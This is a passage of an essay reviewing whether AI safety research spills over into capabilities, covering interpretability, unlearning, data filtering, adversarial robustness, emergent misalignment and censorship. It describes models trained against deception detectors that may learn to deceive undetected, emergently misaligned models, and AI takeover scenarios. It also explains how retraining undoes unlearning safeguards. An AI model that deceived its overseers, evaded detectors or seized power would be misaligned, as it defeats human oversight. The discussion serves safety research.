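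The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed widely about publishing. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposes secrecy and thinks the choice of project matters more than whether to publish it, since research that would do harm if published is mostly not worth doing. Stephen Casper notes that methods for making models more interpretable usually make them perform worse, which he considers an argument for publishing those methods. Nate Soares's ideal is a large interpretability community that shares everything internally, keeps its results from outsiders and promises not to use them for capabilities.

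Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* draw opposite conclusions from the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. One infers that publishing helps interpretability progress relative to capabilities, because each result adds a lot to a small field. Others infer that most of the people who use a result will use it for capabilities. Neither inference holds for every result. A reader of the case study on H3 points out that a new way to make progress may add little to a field that already has many, but a great deal to one that has found hardly any. That favours publishing a result if capability researchers could have got the same benefit by trial and error.

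Another commenter doubts that anyone can sort results this way in advance, and argues that alignment and capability belong to "one tech tree", just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into a branch for reactors and a branch for bombs. An opponent of secrecy replies that interpretability research largely consists of building software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them and complain about them. This commenter would accept even six months of faster capability progress if it meant that everyone could look inside their models. That trade is reasonable only if developers use the tools to find dangerous behaviour as well as to raise scores.

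### Using interpretability tools in training

A developer with a good deception detector can use it to check a finished model or to train the model not to set it off. Suppose a model deceives its users in 100 test conversations and the detector catches 80 of them. After the developer trains the model against the detector, the detector catches none. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may deceive them in ways the detector misses, and the developer can't tell which from the detector's results. Hobbhahn and Chan call this "leaking the alignment test set" and recommend keeping some safety evaluations in reserve.

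Nanda took a more favourable view of using interpretability to assist RLHF. He expected it to improve both capabilities and alignment, and thought researchers should practise it to learn whether it works or only breaks the tools and makes failures subtler. His position is compatible with the warning as long as the experiments use models that nobody will deploy, but the two conflict once a developer wants to use the method in a product.

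In 2026, such training is practical, at least for mathematics. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model tries each problem several times and is trained on the differences in reward between attempts. If every attempt is wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. Chen and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that separates correct from incorrect solutions, and used it to adjust the training signal for wrong attempts. The model then learned even from problems where every attempt failed, and did better on new problems.

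In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, which would soon expose a model that had learned only to look correct along this direction. Deception has no such check, so the detector may be the best evidence available. A university group would also find it difficult to keep a detector only for testing, because any developer can train against it once the group has published the method.

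## Research that restricts models or exposes their failures

Preference learning and steering get more out of a model, while other safety research takes something away from a model or shows where it fails. Researchers often describe this second kind of work as free of spillover into capability research. A model that knows less about viruses, for example, seems unlikely to be a step towards a stronger one. The claim mostly holds for removing knowledge, but not for making image models robust.

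### Making a trained model forget

*The WMDP Benchmark* contains a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for making models unlearn it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the test's 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. A public exam on weapons could help people build them, so the questions cover closely related knowledge that is not especially dangerous itself. The team also removed anything its experts considered sensitive, and took legal advice on US export controls. It kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a fair substitute for the sensitive ones.

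The unlearning method, which the team calls CUT, resembles steering, except that it changes the model's parameters for good. It starts by computing a direction that leads from expertise to ignorance:

h = M_old("You are a novice at X") − M_old("You are an expert at X")

Here M_old is the original model's hidden state at one layer, and X is a keyword for a dangerous topic. The team then trains the model on two sets of text. One contains biology papers and computer code related to the dangerous topics, the other ordinary Wikipedia articles. Each has its own loss:

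forget loss = ‖M_new(x) − (M_old(x) + c × h)‖²

retain loss = ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars stand for the distance between two hidden states, c sets how far to move the state, and α sets how much the ordinary text counts. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. If the old state for a virology paper is (3, 1), h is (−1, 0.5) and c is 2, the target is (1, 2). Before training, the new state equals the old one, so the forget loss is 2² + 1² = 5. Training lowers this loss by moving the state towards the target, while the retain loss penalises any change in how the model processes Wikipedia. The team had to change only three layers, which saves memory.

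| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, dangerous biology | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, dangerous computer security | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, dangerous biology | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Yi-34B, dangerous computer security | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| Yi-34B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 25 percent on all these tests, so both models lost most of their knowledge of the dangerous subjects. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. The one that removed the most biology knowledge still left a biology score of 45.2 percent and lowered the MMLU score by almost 5 points.

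By measured effect, unlearning is about as far from capability research as a method can be. Its spillover into general capability is negative, as MMLU scores fell by 1.5 points for Zephyr and 3.9 for Yi. A rough calculation shows that the method did not simply make the models worse at everything. Before unlearning, Yi scored 14.4 points higher than Zephyr on MMLU and 10.8 points higher on dangerous biology, or 0.75 points of biology for each point of MMLU. At that rate, Zephyr's loss on MMLU would explain about 1 point of its 36-point fall in biology, and the other 35 would be differential progress. Two models are too few to establish the rate reliably, but a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

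CUT is less precise than the MMLU averages suggest. Zephyr retained its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The team had collected harmless biology text to protect such knowledge, but found that CUT worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, so the training included no examples of harmless knowledge closely related to what was being removed. Because defenders need to know about computer security as much as attackers do, the team suggests that companies serve the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved users, such as virologists. The team didn't try to unlearn chemistry because it doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

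CUT probably also disrupts how a model processes text on the subjects it targets, as well as removing facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same problem, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. A model that had lost only its biology knowledge could still have used that trick, yet the unlearned models scored around 30 percent. Probes trained on the hidden states did only slightly better than guessing, so the knowledge was at least not easy to read from those states.

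The main weakness is that people can teach a model again. According to O'Brien and colleagues, anyone who can change a model's parameters can undo existing safeguards of this type with a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer. Unlearning may therefore protect a closed model, which is what the WMDP team had in mind, but it does little for an open-weight one. The team's own data shows how hard later use is to control. The biology papers it collected to make models forget are also good material for making them remember, and O'Brien and colleagues used them for exactly that when they tested their own safeguard. (Researchers have to apply for access to this set.)

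### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep models from learning the dangerous material by filtering it out of the training text. They first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list drawn from 24,453 biology papers. This step cleared more than 90 percent of documents. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then classified the flagged documents by whether they were really about dangerous biology. Together, the two stages used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the main model.

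The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text. For another, the team skipped the filter's second stage and removed every document the keyword list flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main part of training. For a third, the team used the keyword list alone in the main part and both stages in the final part, where the filter then removed about half as much.

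The filtered models did no better than chance on tests of dangerous biology when they weren't shown a list of answers to compare. Their general abilities seemed unaffected, based on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The team left out the four subjects closest to biology.

To test resistance to retraining, the team trained the models on the dangerous biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. This was over ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards applied after training could withstand, yet the filtered models still had much less of the dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered model had at the start. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's hidden states on harmful text, much as CUT does. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles made circuit breaking ineffective but did not increase the filtered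 models' dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very much, because the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. The team hopes good training text will be harder to get than computing power. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when a passage containing the answer came before the question. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and a helpful passage together.

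Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other teams removed toxic text from the training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents, so removing them removes the fact, whereas it can be rude or obliging without having learned anything in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and lists cost, errors and damage to data quality among its drawbacks.

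Any spillover from filtering to capability research would have to come through later use of the method. The trained models don't help capability researchers, because the team stopped training early and other open-weight models of that size are better. But developers already sort their training text for quality, and a method that can find one type of document among hundreds of millions with little computing can find other types too. The safety and capability uses are closer in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the models lost less of their other knowledge. For their largest models, the filter slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have. This required a way to label tokens and train accurate classifiers that need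 little computing. A developer could presumably train a similar classifier to select the most useful text.

Spillover can happen this way, but it is probably minor because frontier developers have strong reasons to build good filters even without help from safety researchers. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several developers already say that they filter harmful content from their training data, although none explains in detail what it removes or how well the filtering works. This partly answers Hendrycks and Mazeika's worry that companies won't adopt methods that make models less capable, because companies seem willing to give up knowledge that few customers need.

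### Training image models on altered pictures

An attacker can change a photograph of a pig so slightly that nobody sees the difference, and an ordinary image classifier will call it an airliner. Adversarial training is the standard defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after the worst possible change δ of limited size:

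ordinary training: minimise the average of L(x, y; θ)

adversarial training: minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and ε is the largest change allowed. In practice, a program searches for a harmful change to each picture and trains the model on the changed version. A larger ε makes the model resistant to stronger attacks but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, report that ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an ImageNet accuracy of 75.8 percent with ordinary training, 70.4 percent with ε = 1 and 62.8 percent with ε = 3.

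In 2022, safety researchers cited robustness as an example of work that doesn't spill over into capabilities, arguing that almost none of its papers had raised accuracy. The 2024 correlations for image models also support this. But Salman's team, from MIT and Microsoft, had already shown that robust networks could be more useful despite being less accurate.

The team took networks trained on ImageNet and adapted them to 12 other sets of pictures, including aircraft, pets and food. Developers use this method, called transfer learning, when they have too few pictures to train a network from scratch. They can freeze the network and train only a new final layer, or they can continue training the whole network, which takes more computation but often works better. The table gives accuracy in percent.

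| New task | Final layer only: ordinary | Final layer only: robust | Whole network: ordinary | Whole network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

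When the team retrained only the final layer, the robust networks scored higher on all 12 tasks, though on three the difference was too small to matter. The comparison slightly favours the robust networks because the team could choose the best of several values of ε for each task. The team used new runs for the final comparison so that a lucky earlier run wouldn't inflate the scores. Robust networks were also better starting points for finding and outlining objects in pictures.

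Salman and colleagues explain the result by two opposing effects. A network transfers better if it is more accurate at the same level of robustness, or more robust at the same level of accuracy. One hypothesis is that an ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that people can't see, which help on ImageNet but not elsewhere. A robust network can't rely on patterns that a tiny change would destroy, so it learns features more like the ones people use. The team left open whether this hypothesis is correct.

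Adversarial training is an awkward case for the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. It has negative spillover when measured by ImageNet accuracy, but performance on 12 new tasks is better evidence of a general capability than performance on the original one. The best value of ε for CIFAR-10 was 3, which lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 13 points. A researcher who followed the test faithfully would have recorded a large loss of capability in a network that later proved more useful.

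The 2020 paper is capability research because its aim is better transfer, though it borrows a technique that others had developed for security. The security work therefore did contribute to capabilities, but only after somebody else had thought of a different use for it. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) had missed this use. It studied how to keep a network robust when adapting it to a new task and, according to Salman and colleagues, found that ordinary networks were more accurate on unaltered pictures.

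The practical gain was modest, averaging less than 1 percentage point when the team retrained the whole network, as a developer who cared about accuracy probably would. Ren and colleagues later cited several robustness methods as differential progress, because they made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable. That judgement may well be right for those methods, but it would be more convincing if somebody had also checked how the robust models perform after adaptation. Jailbreaks are the corresponding problem in language models, but results on small image classifiers are weak evidence about whether defences against jailbreaks would have a similar side effect.

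### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Some safety researchers change models only to find out how they fail. One of the most discussed failures is emergent misalignment, in which developers train a model further on a narrow set of bad examples and it starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) lists harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports among the training sets that researchers have used. Further training can also cause the more familiar problem of weakened refusals, where a model does harm when a user asks for it, but an emergently misaligned model may do harm without being asked.

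The effect isn't a quirk of one model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, down to a rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest change one can make to a whole layer. Such an adapter leaves the original matrix of parameters W alone and adds the product of two lists of numbers:

W_new = W + b aᵀ

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million numbers, but a and b together contain only 8,192. Such a small change can alter a model's behaviour on many subjects, which suggests that something like a general switch already exists inside the model. As further evidence, researchers have found similar directions in the hidden states of separately trained models, and could influence the misbehaviour by shifting the hidden states along these directions.

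The rate at which a misaligned model misbehaves is hard to measure. Usually another language model grades the answers, and the researchers count those below some threshold. If 8 of 100 answers score below 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 20 score below 50, the rate is 8 or 20 percent depending on the threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that rates shift substantially when researchers regrade the same answers with another judge or threshold. The rate also doesn't separate malice from incompetence, since a model that has simply become worse at answering will give some harmful answers too. Even a measurement meant to expose a safety failure can therefore partly reflect the model's capability.

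An explanation of the failure could help a developer more than the misaligned models themselves. The models are no better at anything useful, so a before-and-after test would find no capability gain. Developers often train their models further on narrow sets of examples, and they want the good effects to carry over to other tasks. Someone who understood why bad medical advice changes a model's answers about unrelated subjects might also understand how to get broader improvements from a few good examples.

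*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes closest to a finding of this kind. After narrow training, the model misbehaved broadly but unevenly across test questions, and its hidden states before that training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. Nobody has shown that such predictions work for other kinds of training, but if they did, a developer could estimate the effect of a set of examples before paying to train on it. The causes of emergent misalignment also remain disputed. Still, by Hobbhahn and Chan's criteria for interpretability research, publishing one more example of a failure is nearly harmless, while publishing a theory of how training generalises would call for more caution.

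Knowing about the failure would also be a commercial gain, which is different from spillover. A company that sells a customer-service model wants to be sure that a batch of careless examples won't make the model act against customers.

### Restrictions as instruments of censorship

A safety method can do harm without advancing capabilities. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for one of the leading machine learning conferences, that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. The techniques make a model follow someone's intentions, whether or not those intentions are good. A filter that removes virology from the training data could also be used to remove accounts of a massacre.

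A censor can intervene at each of the three stages where developers control a model. Filtering the training data has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies it later. It also requires the most resources, since the censor needs access to the whole training process and a lot of computing power. Preference learning requires fewer resources but is less thorough. A censor can choose the people who compare answers, or write the guidelines that a model learns to follow. Hidden instructions and output filters on a finished model require almost no resources and are easy to change, but they leave the model's knowledge intact.

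Ball and Hackemann give examples of each. They cite press reports that Chinese companies filter problematic information out of their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. They also cite press reports that China's internet regulator expects a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. For the last stage, they point to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which moved towards his political views, apparently after changes to its hidden instructions.

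The keyword lists look a lot like the first stage of the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, but the Chinese practice is older, with reports dating from 2024, and keyword searching didn't depend on safety research. The later stage, which uses a classifier, is more worrying. Ball and Hackemann note that classifiers can find abstract ideas and viewpoints that no word list would catch, and that they are becoming easier to build. Filtering is attractive against bioweapons because it is hard to reverse by retraining, but this would also make it harder for users to restore what a government had removed. *Deep Ignorance* offers some reassurance, since a filtered model can still use a forbidden text if someone includes it in the prompt.

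A company that can use unlearning or filtering to remove whatever a government dislikes can sell its models in countries that would otherwise exclude them. This doesn't make either technique capability research, but it does weaken the assumption that a researcher who avoids working on capabilities also avoids doing harm.

Ball and Hackemann argue that the research should continue because badly aligned models already hurt people, and they cite reported suicides connected with chatbots. Without safeguards, criminals and terrorists could use the models more easily, and the damage would grow as AI systems act with less supervision. They consider the opposite view, that adults should decide for themselves what to read and that ways around a model's restrictions protect people in repressive countries, much as VPNs let them reach blocked websites. They also consider the reply that the danger is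 exaggerated because a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models. That reply seems right about crude censorship, but everyone can see a ban, whereas people using a model that has no information about an event have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Their proposals include independent audits, standard tests for suppressed information, and enough competition that users can switch to another model. They also want researchers to write more honestly about misuse in their papers. Many conferences ask for a statement on the effects of the research, but an analysis of the statements from 2020 found that most authors dealt with the question superficially and stressed the benefits. The guidelines of the conference that accepted their own paper allow a single standard sentence in many cases. A university group that works on unlearning could do better with little extra work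 by testing how easily its method removes knowledge of a historical event as well as knowledge of a virus, though a censor could also learn from the published result how well the method works.

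## Arguments over whether the line exists and whether small spillovers matter

Each of the cases so far depends on classifying one effect of a method as a safety gain and another as a capability gain. Some researchers think this distinction doesn't work for research at all. Others accept it but disagree about whether small spillovers do any harm and whether researchers should make a special effort to avoid them.

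### Alignment as a property of systems

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that the terms "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful for describing AI systems but confusing when applied to research. How many tasks a system does well is a separate question from whether it pursues the goals people want it to. Dividing research into the same two categories would mean sorting it by its effects, and Ngo gives three reasons why that fails.

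One is that effects are hard to foresee, because important research tends to connect distant subjects. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also apply to objects on earth. Ngo expects a deep insight into neural networks to be useful in many ways too, and he lists safety work that has already helped capabilities or plausibly will. The list includes preference learning, steering and scalable oversight. In a study he cites, AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Such a critic can catch misbehaviour, but a developer can also use it to produce better training data. Methods for eliciting what a model knows might similarly bring out knowledge about protein folding that is now hidden in the parameters of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

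Ngo's next reason is that safety researchers disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more existing research she will consider useless or harmful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest and most pessimistic writers, thinks most of it is useless or harmful, whereas Christiano defends his work on preference learning. So two people could agree on all of a paper's effects and still classify it differently.

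Most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capability research. Ngo calls it applications research because it improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to carry over to others. Counting everyone outside safety as a capability researcher therefore makes comparisons of the two groups' sizes misleading.

These reasons aren't equally damaging. The last only shows that a classification needs a category for "neither". The disagreement about good and bad effects is about values, and a general capability score can rise whether or not anyone approves. The difficulty of foreseeing effects is more serious, but mainly for people who want to sort research by its later use. They can still measure what a method does to a given model today.

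A participant in an online discussion made a simpler argument against the distinction, using the example of a chess program. Its developers want it to win, so if alignment means that a system does what its developers intend, a program that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. The participant added that GPT-4's answers match users' intentions better than GPT-3's, mostly because OpenAI used more computing power.

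The usual reply is that alignment concerns what a system is trying to do. A weak program that tries to win but loses every game is perfectly aligned but incapable. If a strong program drags out games it has already won because its training happened to reward long games, it is capable but misaligned. By this definition, faster chips and better network designs advance capability but not alignment. A respondent in the same discussion pointed out that if capability means whatever makes AI more useful, alignment research is by definition part of capability research, though a very small part.

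*When is AI safety research harmful*, another online discussion, also ties the answer to the definition of capability. If capability includes bringing about the outcomes people want, safer systems are more capable because they cause fewer unwanted outcomes. The discussion mentions another connection that is harder to remove by redefining capability. A system that learns human preferences from examples may need to understand people very well, and building one may take substantial advances in AI.

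The definition based on trying is better, but it is hard to apply to a language model. With a chess program, anyone can read the code and see what it optimises. When a language model gives a bad answer, its developers often can't tell whether it misunderstood the question or had no tendency to answer well. A test that counts good answers, such as ETHICS, measures understanding and tendency together, even if they are distinct in principle.

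### Ngo's grid

Since people will keep talking about alignment research anyway, Ngo proposes to define it by its approach, specifically whether a project deals with a model's average behaviour or its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mainly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. He compares this to computer security, where ideally every programmer would write secure software, but in practice building secure systems takes people with different skills who make security their main priority.

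He also asks whether a project tries to make something work or to understand it. He divides projects that aim at understanding into studies of behaviour and studies of cognition, using terms from psychology. Mid-twentieth-century behaviourists described how animals and people respond to stimuli and thought science couldn't study internal mental states. Cognitivists later studied them. His distinctions give a grid with nine fields.

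| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | Preference learning (RLHF) | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimization science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training larger models on more data. AI control is the design of safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them. Concept-based interpretability looks for human concepts in a model's internal states, and mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the steps of its computation. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Ngo classes work near the bottom right as alignment research and work near the top left as capability research, with a spectrum in between. He admits that where he places each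 subject is subjective.

A researcher knows her approach before she starts, so she can use the grid to choose a project, but it won't help her much in predicting spillover. The study of induction heads belongs to mechanistic interpretability, next to the alignment corner, and it helped inspire the H3 architecture. Work on adversarial robustness, in the worst-case column, produced better starting points for transfer learning. Work in the alignment corner may spill over too. Ngo mentions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept its work on agent foundations secret because it thought the work could advance capabilities. He could fairly answer that he wants to direct people towards neglected work that alignment needs, which is a different task from predicting spillover.

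A later reviewer of Ngo's post would replace the grid's "average" and "worst case" with "fragile" and "robust". A fragile method is good enough if its users can repair the system after each failure, but they need a robust one if a single failure would be unacceptable. The reviewer would also separate research that explains a mechanism from research that only finds, for example, that changing some setting raises the score. Fragile, superficial work is often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough for alignment, so safety researchers have a reason to avoid it, even though robust, explanatory work can help capability researchers too.

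The reviewer also says that researchers should begin with theory that nobody can use to build an agent yet, just as someone who has to assemble a dangerous machine should add the part that makes it dangerous last. The reviewer doubts that there is still time to work in that order.

### When a good ratio isn't enough

Many safety researchers accept some spillover as long as their work advances alignment more than capabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI rejects this defence in *A note about differential technological development*. He argues that some safety research has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before, and that no amount of other safety research can make up for the time lost when capabilities advance sooner.

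He illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four 25-year chains that extra researchers can't shorten. If that AI is 26 years away, a result that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish the chains, even if the result also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

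The model can also show when spillover is worth accepting. Let P be the parallel work in person-years, N the number of researchers doing it, and T the number of years until the AI arrives. With one more researcher on each chain, the work is finished in time if

max(25, P / N) ≤ T

A paper that saves s person-years of parallel work and brings AI forward by d years changes P to P − s and T to T − d. The table shows the effect of a paper with s = 300 and d = 2 in two situations. (Apart from the lengths of the work, the 26 years and the loss of two years, the numbers are invented.)

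| | Parallel work has 60 researchers | Parallel work has 30 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work without the paper | 15 years | 30 years |
| Longest chain | 25 years | 25 years |
| AI arrives without the paper | after 26 years | after 28 years |
| Result without the paper | ready 1 year early | 2 years too late |
| Parallel work with the paper | 10 years | 20 years |
| AI arrives with the paper | after 24 years | after 26 years |
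| Result with the paper | 1 year too late | ready 1 year early |

The same paper, with the same ratio of safety to capability, causes the failure if the chains are the bottleneck and prevents it if the field is short of people. Soares is confident that the chains are the bottleneck.

Few papers bring AI forward by two years. A paper that brings it forward by a week would leave almost all of the one-year margin in the first situation, but 53 such papers would use it up. Nobody knows the actual margin. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in a 20-year period that includes year 25, losing one of those roughly 1,040 weeks lowers the chance of finishing the chains by about 0.1 percentage points. On this reasoning every spillover matters at least slightly, but a paper with a large enough benefit can still justify losing a week.

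Soares thinks theoretical understanding is the clearest example of work that has to be done in sequence. A field often has to build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation knows enough to replace them, and he thinks alignment may need several such rounds. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people. He imagines a conscientious capability researcher who objects that once a dangerous system is close, far more people will work on alignment and will have a real system to study. Soares replies that adding researchers can't fit 25 years of consecutive work into the few years he expects will be left by then.

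He makes an exception for some theoretical research that might advance capabilities, because it would shorten the longest chains and the people doing it are less inclined to publish dangerous results. He adds that unconventional research seldom speeds up AI but could speed it up a lot, while a mainstream result usually makes less difference because someone else would have had the idea a few months later.

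Soares says the 25 years are made up, and the conclusion depends on them. A reader of his post raises a deeper problem, arguing that people are bad at reasoning from first principles and will have to experiment. If a chain of theoretical work can't begin until researchers have suitable models to experiment on, it has to be finished in the time between the arrival of those models and the arrival of dangerous ones. A paper that brings both forward by two years doesn't change the length of that period, but a paper that brings only the dangerous models forward by two years still shortens it by two years. Much of the theory that safety researchers want is about how trained networks behave, so at least some of the chains probably can't begin until there are suitable models.

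### The case against avoiding spillover

In January 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained in an interview that people treat capability research as bad and alignment research as good when "they're almost the same thing". He said progress on capabilities had made OpenAI's systems safer, and vice versa. A long argument followed in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*.

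One commenter, who had a personal stake in the question after doing early work on learning from human feedback, thought Altman was wrong about the main danger. If the concern is AI that tries to do harm, the commenter argued, the risk depends on how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Reaching that level sooner doesn't help, because the weaker systems weren't going to kill anyone. But the commenter also thought researchers shouldn't avoid all safety work that improves capabilities. They would be giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays, and the commenter didn't think the drawbacks and benefits were "even close".

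A second commenter, who quoted Hendrycks and Woodside's posts at length, replied that plenty of safety research has no such side effect, and named transparency, anomaly detection and most work on adversarial robustness. The commenter argued that the ratio of safety to capability was the wrong rule to give researchers, although it might be the right measure of a project's value, because people who are uncertain, under competitive pressure and attracted to making models superhuman will misjudge it in their own favour. On this view, a large field needs the simpler aim of minimising measurable spillover.

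The first commenter wanted to see numbers, and suggested judging a project by

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

where X says how much safety progress would make up for one unit of acceleration. A project with 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration is worth 10 − X, and one with 1 unit of safety and no acceleration is worth 1. The first project is better as long as X is less than 9. A strict rule against spillover always chooses the second, which amounts to treating X as extremely large. Soares gives a reason why it might be, but the commenter had seen no plausible calculation that supported this.

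The two also disagreed about whether the supposedly clean subjects are clean. The first commenter pointed out that unreliable models and false statements keep companies from using AI, so any robustness or honesty research that works will make AI more valuable. The second replied that commercial value isn't a general capability. But investors in a race respond to commercial value as well as to capability scores.

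The first commenter agreed that safety researchers shouldn't train larger models sooner just to study their problems, because that work can wait until such models exist and people overrate being first to do something easy. A rule against spillover is different because it would block the work permanently. The commenter also thought critics of ChatGPT should blame its release more than the research behind it. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without creating publicity.

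The argument about rules is more persuasive for university groups, because a researcher can rarely estimate both terms of the formula and has a career interest in overestimating the first. But following the minimum-spillover rule sacrifices little only if she has another project of similar value. If a group's most promising idea would make oversight much better and training slightly more efficient, abandoning it would mean losing a large improvement in oversight, and the formula correctly includes that loss.

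### Who receives the result

The safety researcher Andrew Critch disagrees with both sides, arguing that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An obedient model will help a user write code for an unsafe AI, and an honest one will answer that user's questions correctly. Companies quickly adopt almost any advance in making models do what people want, both in their products and in the internal tools they use to build the next model.

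Critch also separates two questions that the debate tends to merge: whether a result speeds up AI development and whether it makes people less safe. Speeding up AI could sometimes be safer, because if chips keep accumulating while algorithms don't improve, a later breakthrough could run on far more hardware at once and cause a more sudden jump in AI capabilities. He offers no simple test for good research, and asks researchers to think through how the people around them will use their ideas.

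That advice suits someone at a company, who can often predict what her colleagues will do with a method and may be able to object. A university researcher publishes for anyone to use, but she can still ask who would gain most from her work. A tool for testing models from outside mainly helps auditors who couldn't otherwise test them, since developers already have full access, whereas a cheaper training method helps everyone who trains models.

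Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a related argument in *Misalignment or misuse?* about future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned system might seize power, while an aligned one would do what some group of people want, and they could use it to dominate everyone else. Without alignment, they could hardly do this, because they couldn't rely on the system to follow their plan.

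One reply is that a system could be aligned with everyone's interests, which would leave nobody to exploit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this is possible in principle, but object that preference learning and the steering of internal states can instil almost any set of goals, so whoever controls a model can use these methods to replace its original goals. They quote Anthropic researchers who acknowledged that their own method of training with AI feedback makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". Training a model to refuse harmful requests is meant to prevent misuse, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a little further training removes them.

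They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system has goals that match its controllers' current goals, while a dynamically aligned one keeps matching them as they change. If the controllers later turn to crime, a statically aligned system may stop being useful to them, while a dynamically aligned one will keep serving them. But a statically aligned system may also become misaligned with people whose goals have changed for good reasons. Many safety researchers want systems that people can correct at any time, but a system that accepts every correction will also accept bad ones.

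Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the tradeoff between reducing the risk of AI takeover and reducing the risk of catastrophic misuse varies in size between methods, and that it doesn't force anyone to choose one disaster or the other. As an invented example, suppose a method lowers the risk of takeover from 10 to 6 percent but raises the risk of misuse from 3 to 5 percent. The sum falls from 13 to 11 percent, so the method is still worth having, but it lowers the total by 2 points rather than 4. They expect work on robustness to avoid most of the tradeoff, because it keeps a system's behaviour stable without giving anyone a new way to redirect it. They also favour methods of AI control and, above all, better governance, such as risk assessments by outsiders and measures against racing.

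The argument is speculative, as they say, and it concerns systems more powerful than any they could study. But misuse by a model's operators, like censorship, is a harm that no test for spillover would detect.

### How much safety research speeds up AI

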